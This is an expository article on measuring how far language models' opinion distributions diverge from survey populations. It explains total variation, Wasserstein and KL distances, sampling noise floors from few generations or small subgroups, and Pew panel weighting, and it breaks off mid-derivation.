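# Estimating opinion divergences from small survey samples and few model generations

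## Comparing the opinions of people and models

When a population answers a survey question with a fixed list of answers, some percentage of people choose each answer. A large language model, a program trained to produce text, can answer the same question many times, and it also gives each answer some percentage of the time. Either set of percentages is an opinion distribution. Researchers now routinely measure how far a model's opinion distribution is from that of a country or a social group, and some train models to match the human distribution more closely.

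Researchers have to estimate the divergence between people's opinions and a model's from samples. A survey reaches a few hundred or a few thousand people out of millions, and researchers often ask a model the same question only ten or thirty times. Part of any measured divergence is therefore due to chance in who responded and what the model generated. For answers that few people give, this sampling error can be larger than the share of people who give them.

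### Why match a population, and when not to

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual name for the aim of matching a population's shares of responses, distributional pluralism, in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for any question, it is as likely to give each response as the population is. They contrast this with presenting every reasonable view in one reply and with adopting a particular view on request, neither of which requires matching the population's percentages.

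The percentages matter when a model is used in place of people. Social scientists use models to test a questionnaire before paying respondents, or to simulate a population whose members interact. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a Californian voter who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure that nobody has polled extensively.

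Models do not match the opinions of populations well by default. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of the US public and 60 groups within it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, even where people disagreed. Training can help. Jo fitted a small model to the answer shares in OpinionQA, and its mean distance from the public fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions not used in training.

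A perfect match is not always desirable, though. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of what a model should perhaps not match, and they offer their metric as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Sorensen and colleagues point out that, by definition, a model that reproduces opinions in proportion also reproduces the harmful ones in proportion. They suggest restricting the match to a window of reasonable answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which trains models on the survey answers of social groups, also warns about spreading bias and stereotypes.

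Whether a model should reproduce people's opinions depends on what it is for. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Omitting an offensive minority view is a mistake in a pollster's model, but it may be what the developer of a public chatbot intended.

### The running example

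The example used throughout is an invented survey item that asks how people would feel about a family of another religion moving in next door. It offers four ordered answers: (A) glad, (B) indifferent, (C) uneasy, and (D) the family should not be allowed to move in. Among people, 40 percent choose A, 35 percent B, 22 percent C and 3 percent D. Answer D makes up the harmful tail of the distribution, which consists of answers that express prejudiced or dangerous views and that few people choose.

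Often only a small share of people choose an option at the end of a scale. For example, Jo reproduces a Pew question that asks what priority the federal government should give to higher spending on education. 53.8 percent of people called it a top priority, and 3.9 percent chose the last of the four options, that it should not be done.

In the example, the model picks A 45 percent of the time, B 35 percent, C 19 percent and D 1 percent. It picks D a third as often as people do, which is an error for the pollster but possibly an improvement for the chatbot. A developer who wants the model to match people's opinions without reproducing their prejudice can add a harm penalty to the training loss. This penalty grows with the share of the model's answers that fall in the harmful tail.

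### Three distances

Write p for the shares of people, q for the shares of the model, and let i run over the answers.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It equals the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to agree.

The Wasserstein distance (W1) is the least total movement of share along the answer scale that turns one distribution into the other. With answers one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

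W1 = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Here Pₖ is the share of people who chose answer k or an earlier one, and Qₖ is the same total for the model.

KL divergence is the average log ratio of the shares of people to those of the model, weighted by the shares of people:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

| Answer | People | Model | Model minus people | Gap in running totals | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.047 |
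| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Distance | | | TV = 0.05 | W1 = 0.12 | KL = 0.018 |

Turning the people's distribution into the model's means moving three percentage points from C to A, which is two steps, and two points from D to A, which is three steps, so W1 is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. Santurkar and colleagues divide W1 by its largest possible value (here 3) and subtract the result from 1, which gives the model a score of 0.96. KL depends on direction, and swapping people and model gives 0.014. The table uses the direction that matters for training with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which differs from this KL only by a constant that the model cannot change.

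Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to predict how the public as a whole and six groups within it would answer 59 four-option Pew questions about economics. Its average TV was 0.142 and its average W1 was 0.267, compared with 0.271 and 0.582 for giving every option 25 percent. The model in the example is a very good match by these standards.

TV and KL ignore the order of the answers. Suppose that everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues point out that the two models are equally wrong by these measures. TV is 1 and KL is infinite for both. W1 is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, which is why they chose it.

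W1 can also understate changes in the harmful tail, because it doesn't account for how rare an opinion was to begin with. For example, one model might copy the people exactly except that it moves two percentage points from D to C, which cuts D from 3 percent to 1. Another might move two points from B to A instead. W1 and TV are both 0.02 for each model, although the first has lost two thirds of the D answers and the second has barely changed two common opinions. KL is 0.0138 for the first model and 0.0011 for the second, about thirteen times smaller. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example, in which a group answers 70, 20 and 10 percent and a model gives 70, 30 and 0. TV is only 0.1, even though the model has dropped a view held by one person in ten.

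KL is the most sensitive of the three distances to rare answers, so it also reacts strongly to errors in measuring how often those answers occur. This weakens the case for using it when rare, harmful answers matter.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The shares of people who hold each opinion come from a survey, so they always have sampling noise. Whether the model's shares also have sampling noise depends on how the researcher obtains them.

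Token probabilities have no sampling error. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before it writes anything. A researcher can label the answers A to D, read off the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to one. This gives each answer's share directly, even if it is only 1 percent, without counting generated responses. The probabilities change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and not every company reveals them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, could not get them for GPT-5.5 or through Anthropic's interface.

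Estimates from repeated generations are fully subject to sampling noise. Each generation is one answer sampled from the model, and the researcher counts the answers as a pollster would. Budgets limit researchers to a few generations. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models play individual respondents, they got about ten answers per question and group, and they warn against using those answers to judge absolute accuracy. If a model gives answer D 1 percent of the time, about nine out of ten batches of ten answers will not include it.

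A stated distribution is a list of percentages that the model writes on request. No responses are counted, so it has no sampling noise like a poll's, but the list is generated text and can change between runs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked GPT-4o-mini to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the answers, repeated the exercise four times, and found an average TV of about 0.119 between runs. The models they tested also tended to give round numbers, often multiples of 25 or 50, which can represent a true share of 30 in 1,000 only roughly.

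Different ways of reading a model's distribution give different results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate the coin. The token probabilities were far from the true rate, while the stated percentages and a string of 30 simulated flips came much closer. On survey-type questions, GPT-4 had an average TV of 0.550 by token probabilities and 0.229 by stated distribution. Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar difference in a version of Olmo trained to follow instructions, which scored 0.185 when it stated the public's distribution and 0.427 when it answered as members of the public.

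The two kinds of output also differ in meaning. A model that picks D in 3 percent of its generations expresses a prejudice, rather than just describing it as a model does when it states "3 percent would not allow the family to move in". This difference matters for harmful answers.

### Why samples make distances too large

The obvious way to estimate a distance is to count the answers in each sample, turn the counts into shares, and put those shares into the formula as if they were the true ones. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, call this the plug-in approach. Nearly every published distance between people and models is a plug-in estimate, at least on the human side.

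A plug-in estimate of a distance has two kinds of error. Its variance measures how much it scatters from one sample to another, and its finite-sample bias is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true distance. Averaging over many questions reduces the variance but not the bias. If sampling adds 0.05 to the estimated distance on a typical question, it also adds about 0.05 to the average over all 1,498 questions in OpinionQA, and the narrow error bar around that average does not account for this bias.

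The bias in the estimated distance is easiest to see when people and the model agree exactly. Suppose both choose answer A 40 percent of the time, but A's share is 43 percent in one batch of generations and 37 percent in another. Averaging the two shares gives the correct 40 percent because the errors cancel, but the average distance is three points instead of the true zero, because distances are never negative.

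If a question has two answers and both people and the model split evenly between them, the true total variation (TV) distance is 0. A researcher who draws two generations from the model will get different answers half the time, and the estimated TV distance will be 0. The other half of the time the generations agree, so the model appears to always give one answer and the estimate is 0.5. The estimate therefore averages 0.25 instead of 0.

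The noise floor is this average distance for a perfect match. Rennard and Xypolopoulos apply the idea to the human side, where even a perfect simulator of a survey group would score above zero because the group's recorded shares are estimates. The floor depends on the distance measure, the number of answer options and the size of both samples.

The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. Suppose the model gives A five points more often than people do. Sampling errors of three points in either direction then produce measured gaps of eight and two, which average to the correct five. Sampling error therefore adds most to the distance of a model that matches people well and little to that of a model that matches them poorly, which makes the poor model look better by comparison. Subtracting the whole noise floor from every score would overcorrect the scores of poorly matching models.

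Other divergences have this problem too. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) shows an upward bias for the squared Wasserstein distance, and Bu and colleagues note that the bias is infinite for KL because a sample can miss an answer entirely. Smoothing the sample shares before plugging them in does not help in the worst case. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017), which studies a distance equal to twice the TV, proves that any such adjustment that ignores the other distribution leaves an expected squared error at least on the order of the number of answers divided by the number of samples.

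*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) estimates how differently Republicans and Democrats have spoken in the US Congress since 1873. There are so many phrases that one party uses many of them more than the other by chance, and a plug-in estimate counts these chance differences as partisan. With a correction for this bias, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech was 54 percent in 1873–75, 57 percent in 1989–90 and 73 percent by 2007–09. Uncorrected estimates from the same records showed Congress as no more partisan than in the past. Because a survey item has only four answers, the bias is far milder with a thousand respondents, but not with ten generations from a model.

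## Thirty answers from a model: how small samples inflate total variation

In their 2024 benchmark, Meister and colleagues asked five language models to answer survey questions as members of a given group would, such as Democrats or the public of a particular country. In one condition, the model wrote thirty answers in a row as a string of letters like ABBBAABD, and the share of each letter served as its opinion distribution. With only thirty answers, even a model that matched the group perfectly would have had an average total variation (TV) of 0.115. The best model in this condition scored 0.278.

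### The benchmark and its scores

There were 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from a collection of cross-national surveys called GlobalOpinionQA, and 235 about books. For the book questions, 346 people rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to read each book. The prompt either just named the group or also showed the group's real answers to five similar questions. The scores below are TVs averaged over all the questions and both kinds of prompt.

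| | Stated distribution | Thirty sampled answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.084 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.027 |
| Perfect match | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

Guessing the same percentage for every option scored 0.363. Meister and colleagues got the 0.115 by drawing thirty answers at random from the human distribution and scoring them. They call this the discretization error, and it is the noise floor from sampling only thirty model answers.

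These models are now old, but the newer results are mixed. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on economic questions, and its stated distributions had about half the TV of a uniform guess, compared with 62 percent for the 2024 Opus. There is less sign of progress on the original three datasets. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six later models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their stated distributions had an average TV of 0.288 when the prompt only named the group. The five models of 2024 averaged 0.276 under that kind of prompt, on a somewhat different set of countries.

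### Deriving the floor

Suppose that a model's true shares are exactly those of the people. In m independent generations, the share that falls on answer i has a standard deviation of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m). If the errors follow a bell curve, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. TV is half the sum of these errors over the answers:

Floor ≈ ½ Σ √(2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (πm))

In the running example, where 40, 35, 22 and 3 percent of people choose A to D, the shares in thirty generations differ from these by 0.071, 0.069, 0.060 and 0.025 on average. Half the sum of these errors is the expected total variation, 0.113. The error for D is almost as large as D's share, which is a separate problem for rare harmful answers. The calculation treats the human shares as exact.

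The next table gives the floor for four sample sizes. Its last column gives the average score of the example's imperfect model, which picks the four options 45, 35, 19 and 1 percent of the time and has a true TV of 0.05.

| Generations | Perfect match (true TV 0) | Example model (true TV 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| 30 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

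(The bell-curve formula gives 0.196 for ten generations. The table uses the exact figure.)

The floor falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many generations. Reducing it to 0.01 for this question would take about 3,800 generations.

With thirty generations, the measured difference between the two models is only 0.007, although the real difference is 0.05. With ten, the imperfect model scores slightly better than the perfect one because it chooses A more often and C and D less often, so its sample shares vary less overall. Averaging over more questions of this kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

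The floor also depends on the question. If K options are equally popular, the formula becomes 0.4 × √((K − 1)/m), which for thirty generations gives 0.07 with two options, 0.13 with four and 0.15 with five. The floor is lower when most people choose the same answer. For example, on a GlobalOpinionQA question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, 95 percent of people in Pakistan called it unacceptable, while in Britain 47 percent said it is not a moral issue and 39 percent found it acceptable. With thirty generations the floor is about 0.05 for Pakistan and 0.11 for Britain, so a model that matched both countries perfectly would seem to be more than twice as far from Britain as from Pakistan.

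This probably explains why the floor that Meister and colleagues report differs between datasets. It is 0.136 on OpinionQA, 0.115 on the book ratings, and 0.092 on GlobalOpinionQA, where opinion within a country is often lopsided.

### Why the floor cannot be subtracted

Subtracting 0.115 from GPT-4's sampled score of 0.278 would overcorrect it, because noise adds less to the score of a model whose answers are far from the people's. How much less depends on where the model's errors lie.

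Suppose people choose each of a question's four options equally often, and two models both have a true TV of 0.229. The first model spreads its error evenly, with about 36 percent on each of two options and 14 percent on each of the others. The second has 48 percent on one option, 2 percent on another and the correct 25 percent on each of the remaining two. With thirty generations, the estimated TV averages about 0.24 for the first model and about 0.29 for the second.

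The first model is wrong on every option by more than the typical sampling error, so the sampling errors mostly cancel. The second model is right on two options, where any sampling error increases the distance, and these two options account for nearly all of the inflation.

The floor for this question is 0.126. Subtracting it would give 0.11 for the first model and 0.17 for the second, but the correct value for both is 0.229.

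Subtracting the floor still gives a bound on the true distance. On average, sampling can't reduce the distance, and it can't add more than the floor calculated from the model's own shares, so the true distance lies between the average score minus this floor and the average score. If GPT-4's own floor is close to 0.115, its true sampled distance is between 0.163 and 0.278. Rennard and Xypolopoulos face the same problem with noise in their survey data. They also note that TV "does not subtract linearly" and treat such corrected errors as bounds.

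### How much of the gap between stating and sampling is noise?

Meister and colleagues concluded that models can describe a group's opinions more accurately than they can simulate them. They measured this "knowledge-to-simulation gap" as the percentage by which total variation rises when a model samples answers instead of stating the distribution. The gap was 21 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for Opus. But only the sampled distribution contains sampling noise.

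Suppose GPT-4 sampled its answers from exactly the distribution it states, which has a TV of 0.229. In the two four-option cases above, thirty draws would raise this by 0.01 or by 0.06. The reported gap is 0.049, so noise could account for between a fifth of it and all of it. Noise could also explain the whole gap for Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, since both gaps are below 0.06. The gaps for Opus and Llama, 0.099 and 0.084, are larger than the noise in either case, which suggests that these two models were worse at sampling. This isn't certain, because the average may include questions on which the model was almost exactly right and noise added the full floor.

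On the book ratings the gap sometimes ran the other way. When the prompt didn't name a group, GPT-4 scored 0.220 by sampling and 0.230 by stating. Noise can only have raised the first number on average, so its sampled answers were probably closer to people's than its stated percentages were. A uniform guess scored 0.223 on these questions. That looks like a tie with GPT-4's sampled answers, but the uniform guess has no sampling noise on the model's side, so GPT-4 was probably better. (All three scores share the noise in the human ratings, of which there were only 18 per book and group.)

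To find how much of the gap is noise, a researcher can draw thirty answers from the model's stated percentages with a random number generator and score those answers in place of the percentages. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the score the model would get if it sampled perfectly from its stated percentages, and any remaining gap is due to the model.

Larger samples also reduce this inflation. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two methods on three pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version trained further to be an assistant. For the sampled condition, they generated 100 free-text answers per question and used a second language model to sort them into the four options. About 80 percent of the base models' answers were usable, so the floor is at most 0.08.

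| | Stated TV | Sampled TV | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 0.213 | 0.458 | 0.245 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 | −0.030 |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 0.285 | 0.372 | 0.087 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 | 0.051 |
| Olmo 3 32B, assistant | 0.185 | 0.427 | 0.242 |

For the two larger assistants, the difference is about three times the most that noise could add. The assistants kept giving similar answers, and the share of word pairs that two of their answers had in common was 8 to 14 times as high as for the base models. So the gap between stating and sampling is real for these assistants. For the base models, the gap is small enough to be noise, and the 7B base model did better by sampling.

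The sorting step adds an error that more generations would not remove. A researcher sorted 200 of the answers by hand and agreed with the second model on 74 percent of them.

Asking a model to state a distribution avoids sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how the model itself answers. Liu and colleagues compared the most popular answer in a model's stated distribution with the answer that has the highest token probability, which the model gives when it always picks the likeliest token. Across the benchmark's three datasets, the two agreed only 71.6 percent of the time. A model can therefore state a distribution close to the public's but usually give a different answer itself.

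### Thirty letters in one output

The formula for the floor assumes that the thirty answers are independent, like those of thirty respondents who can't hear each other. When a model writes thirty letters in one output, each letter can depend on the ones before it. When Meister and colleagues had GPT-4 write out thirty coin flips, its probability of heads changed with the position in the sequence.

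This dependence can lower or raise the noise. A model that has written too many As might compensate with other letters. If it did this perfectly in the running example, it would write twelve As, ten Bs, seven Cs and one D, and the TV would be 0.017, which is only rounding error, instead of 0.113. A model might also settle into a pattern early and repeat it. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.1, thirty answers would be as informative as about eight independent ones, and the floor would double to 0.22.

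Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, either 1,000 in one output or one in each of 1,000 separate requests. One distribution was a biased coin that gives heads 70 percent of the time. In a single output, one model's share of heads was within a hundredth of a percentage point of 70 percent. A thousand independent flips would typically miss by more than a full point, so the model must have been adjusting later flips to offset earlier ones.

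*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found sequences that repeated every ten values and models that always began a list with numbers from the same narrow range. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) found that numbers in a single output were strongly correlated with the ones before them.

Separate requests make the answers independent, so the formula applies, but they can also make the answers much worse. When Zhao and colleagues asked for one coin flip at a time, most of the models were off by about 30 percentage points, the same error a model would make by answering heads every time. Ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test for all 15 distributions. When the models gave all their answers in a single output, the median model passed the test for one of the 15.

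A researcher who uses long outputs can still measure the noise in them by generating the whole output several times and calculating the total variation between repeats. The benchmark's 0.115 doesn't measure that noise, because it comes from independent random draws rather than the models' own sequences.

### When more generations stop helping

Generating thousands of answers would remove the noise but not the model's own error. The measured distance would therefore settle at the model's true distance from the public, not at zero.

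Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, show that extra simulated answers can be harmful if a researcher treats them like answers from people. Suppose that 40 percent of people would say yes to a question, but the model says yes 60 percent of the time. With five simulated answers, a confidence interval for the share of people who say yes is so wide that it probably includes 40 percent. In their illustration, the interval no longer includes 40 percent after about 18 answers. With 10,000 answers, the interval would be very narrow and close to 60 percent.

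They therefore choose the number of simulated answers, k, so that the interval is wide enough to allow for the model's own error. In its simplest form, the interval is

simulated average ± z · s · √(C/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, and C is a factor above 1 that widens it. The widening is necessary because an ordinary interval can fall short of 95 percent coverage at every k when the model's average is off.

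To choose k, the researcher needs a set of similar questions that people have already answered:

1. For each of these questions, compute the interval from the first k simulated answers.
2. Count how often the average from the human survey falls outside the interval.
3. Take the largest k for which this happens on at most 2.5 percent of the questions, and for which the same is true of every smaller k.

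The limit is 2.5 percent rather than 5 because the survey average is an estimate. Suppose an interval lies entirely above the true human average. The survey average is about equally likely to be above or below the true average, and whenever it is below, the interval misses it too. So the interval misses the survey average at least half as often as it misses the true average. If it misses the survey average less than 2.5 percent of the time, it misses the true average less than 5 percent of the time.

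The guarantee is weaker than 95 percent because the method uses a limited number of known questions, J. For a new question, the interval includes the true human average with a probability of at least about 0.95 − √(2/J). This is 86 percent with 231 questions, the number available for choosing k in the OpinionQA experiment. In practice, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often.

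The guarantee holds for any model, because a bad one gets a small k and a wide interval. But it holds only on average, over questions like the ones used to choose k. If those are mostly about science and health, it gives little assurance for a question on religious prejudice.

Huang and colleagues also interpret k/C as the number of people the model is worth. They imagine the model as a call centre that sends each request to one member of a fixed staff, drawn at random from the population. A thousand requests to a centre with 58 staff reveal precisely what those 58 people think, but the centre's average still differs from the population's by as much as a poll of 58 people would. In the running example, the model picks A five points too often, which is a typical error for a poll of about 100 people.

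On OpinionQA, GPT-4o ranked highest of the eight models tested and was worth about 58 people. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo came next, ahead of the newer GPT-5 mini. For predicting whether students would answer school mathematics questions correctly, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer.

These numbers give a rough idea of when to stop generating answers. If a model is worth 58 people, sampling only thirty generations adds about twice as much squared error as the model's own mismatch does. Sampling a thousand adds only about a seventeenth as much, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the model's mismatch.

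Using a larger model may not remove this error either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, from one with 8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on American and international surveys. All four exaggerated how much people's opinions depend on the group they belong to, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

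A model can have a high effective number of people and still get rare opinions wrong. On OpinionQA, Huang and colleagues turn the answers into scores and compare only the averages. In the running example, scoring the answers A to D from 1 to 4 gives people an average of 1.88. A model that never answers D, but answers A 40 percent of the time, B 32 percent and C 28 percent, has the same average. By this measure, its effective number of people would be unlimited, although it has lost the harmful tail completely.

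## Pew subgroups: how much of the distance is survey noise

Researchers can reduce the noise in a model's answers by generating more of them. They usually can't add human respondents, because the survey is over. The survey's sampling noise rarely matters for the American public as a whole, but for a small religious minority it can be as large as the error of a good model.

The best-documented case is the American Trends Panel, run by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The panel has more than 10,000 adults who take surveys online, according to Pew's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?* Pew picks addresses at random from the postal service's list, invites one adult per household, and provides tablets to people without internet access. Pew calls each survey a wave and sends many waves to only part of the panel.

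The polls in OpinionQA are waves of this panel from 2017 to 2021. The smallest, from December 2018, had 2,524 respondents, and the largest had 10,221. Santurkar and colleagues defined the dataset's 60 groups by traits such as age, education, religion and party.

A group that makes up 1 percent of the smallest wave has about 25 members, and some real groups are this small. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) lists the shares of 22 groups in a wave with 2,596 respondents, and these shares work out to about 52 Jews, 23 Hindus and 18 Muslims. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41 December 2018 Final Topline* (2019) shows that several questions went to only half the sample, which would leave 12 or 13 people in a 1 percent group.

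The same wave includes a real answer comparable to answer D in the running example. When Pew asked about the growing number of marriages between people of different races, 3 percent of adults called it a very bad thing for the country. At that rate, a group of 25 would contain fewer than one such person on average.

### Weights and effective sample size

Survey panels don't perfectly represent the country. Pew's, for example, has too many college graduates and too few young adults. One remedy is to invite a larger share of the panelists from underrepresented groups. Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* reports that for the 2018 wave, Pew invited every panelist without internet access, 57 percent of the others who had a high school education or less, and only 4 percent of those who fell into none of its underrepresented categories.

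Pew then gives each respondent a weight. People from underrepresented groups count for more than one person and others for less, so that the weighted sample matches the population on traits such as age, education, religion and party.

Weights reduce bias but usually add noise, because the results depend more on a few people. Suppose one of 25 respondents picks D. D's share is 4 percent if everyone counts equally, but 11 percent if that person's weight is three times everyone else's. Pew limits this effect by trimming the most extreme weights, typically at about the 1st and 99th percentiles.

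Leaving out the weights can also change the tail. Jo reports that 3.9 percent of people said the government should not increase spending on education. Pew's weighted figure is 5 percent, and missing weights could explain the difference.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one. If the weights are unrelated to the answers, it is

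n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For example, if 50 respondents have a weight of 1 and another 50 have a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 200² / 500 = 80. The design effect is the actual number of respondents divided by the effective number, here 100 / 80 = 1.25.

Pew's published margins of error take the weights into account, so they can be used to calculate the effective sample size. For a share of 50 percent, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 0.98/√n_eff. Two later surveys are useful comparisons for the 2018 wave, one from Pew Research Center (2021) and one from Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2025).

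| Survey | Respondents | Margin of error | Effective sample size | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 2,524 | ±2.5 points | about 1,540 | 1.6 |
| 2021 | 5,109 | ±2.1 points | about 2,180 | 2.3 |
| August 2025 | 5,153 | ±1.6 points | about 3,750 | 1.4 |

The last two surveys have almost the same number of respondents, but the 2025 survey is as informative as a random sample 70 percent larger than the 2021 one.

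Pew publishes margins of error for some groups and supplies others on request. The same formula gives a margin of about 20 points for a group of 25 respondents with equal weights, and about 25 points with a design effect of 1.6.

These margins cover only chance. The response rate, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 5.3 percent in the 2018 wave and 3 percent in 2025. If the people who declined hold different opinions, the weights may not correct for the difference. Pew also notes that the Hispanic respondents in 2018 were mostly born in the US and English-speaking. A noise floor doesn't include errors caused by who ends up in the sample in these ways.

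### The floor for Wasserstein distance

OpinionQA and SubPOP, a dataset by Suh and colleagues, both use the Wasserstein distance (W1). W1 adds up the gaps between running totals, so its noise floor depends on the errors in those totals.

Suppose that a model matches the population exactly and that its own shares contain no noise. In a random sample of n people, the running total Pₖ has a standard deviation of √(Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)/n). As with total variation, the average size of a bell-shaped error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

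Floor ≈ Σ √(2Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) / (πn))

In the running example, the cumulative totals after A, B and C are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.97. With 25 respondents, their average errors are 0.078, 0.069 and 0.027, which sum to 0.174. Dividing that sum by 3, the largest possible W1 for four options, gives 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The next table uses this scale, on which the example's imperfect model has a true distance of 0.040.

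| Respondents | Perfect match (true distance 0) | Example model (true distance 0.040) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,524 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0.058 | 0.065 |

If a model is equally wrong about two groups, one with 1,000 respondents and one with 25, it will appear about 60 percent further from the smaller group. A perfect model of the small group would score worse, on average, than the imperfect model of the large one.

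These figures assume equal weights. With a design effect of 1.6, the floor for 25 respondents rises to 0.074.

### SubPOP's noise floors

SubPOP contains 3,229 training questions from the American Trends Panel, along with how 22 groups answered them. Suh and colleagues used it to train four language models to predict what share of a named group chose each answer, with KL divergence as the loss. They tested the models on 500 OpinionQA questions from 14 waves left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

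The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an average distance of 0.138 from the groups on OpinionQA before training and 0.094 after it. Giving every option the same share scored 0.178. The average noise floor was 0.031, but it varied widely between groups. It was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over, 0.043 for people without a high school diploma, and 0.089 for Muslims. (The formula in the paper doesn't divide W1 by its maximum, but the size of these scores suggests that the calculation did.)

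Suh and colleagues estimated the floors with a bootstrap, which treats the survey sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it:

1. Take all the respondents in a group, across all the waves.
2. Draw the same number of people from them at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each person keeps their weight and all their answers.
3. Calculate the weighted answer shares in the new sample, and their distance from the original shares, for every question.
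4. Average the distances over the questions.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the mean and the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

Drawing whole people rather than separate answers matters because the same few people answer many of the questions. If a wave happens to include unusually conservative Muslims, its results for Muslims will be too conservative on many questions, and averaging over the questions won't remove the error.

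The floors follow the square-root rule closely. In the wave with 2,596 respondents, Hindus made up 0.9 percent and Muslims 0.7 percent, so the floor for Muslims should be about 1.13 times as high. The bootstrap gives 0.089 for Muslims and 0.079 for Hindus, a ratio of 1.13. The list of group sizes puts atheists at 0.6 percent, which is probably a mistake, because by the same rule their floor of 0.035 would fit a group of about 5 percent.

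A larger subgroup doesn't always have a lower floor. Hispanic respondents outnumber Black respondents in the same list, 15.2 percent to 9.6 percent, but their floor is higher, at 0.044 compared with 0.031. Uneven survey weights could explain this, since the bootstrap includes the weights.

The bootstrap misses some of the noise. If nobody in a group picked D, nobody in the new samples will pick it either, so the estimated floor is too low for rare answers. The bootstrap also misses the effect of how the questions were chosen. Santurkar and colleagues selected these 500 because the groups often disagreed on them. In small groups, some of that disagreement is chance, so the selection favours questions on which a small group's answers happened to look unusual. The bootstrap can't correct for this because it resamples answers only to the selected questions.

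A model can score below the floor, which Suh and colleagues call a lower bound, by learning the peculiarities of the sample. This could have happened here because panelists take part in many waves, so some of the same people probably answered both the training and the test questions. The General Social Survey provides a check because it has its own respondents. Llama 3 70B scored 0.096 on it, with a floor of 0.033. Both figures are close to those for OpinionQA, so the overlap in respondents probably didn't help much.

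### How much of the score is noise?

As with total variation, subtracting the floor gives only a lower bound on the true distance, here 0.094 − 0.031 = 0.063.

A better estimate comes from assuming that the model's errors in the running totals are bell-shaped across questions and independent of the survey's errors. The variances of the two errors then add up, and since the average size of a bell-shaped error is proportional to its standard deviation,

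measured distance² ≈ true distance² + floor²

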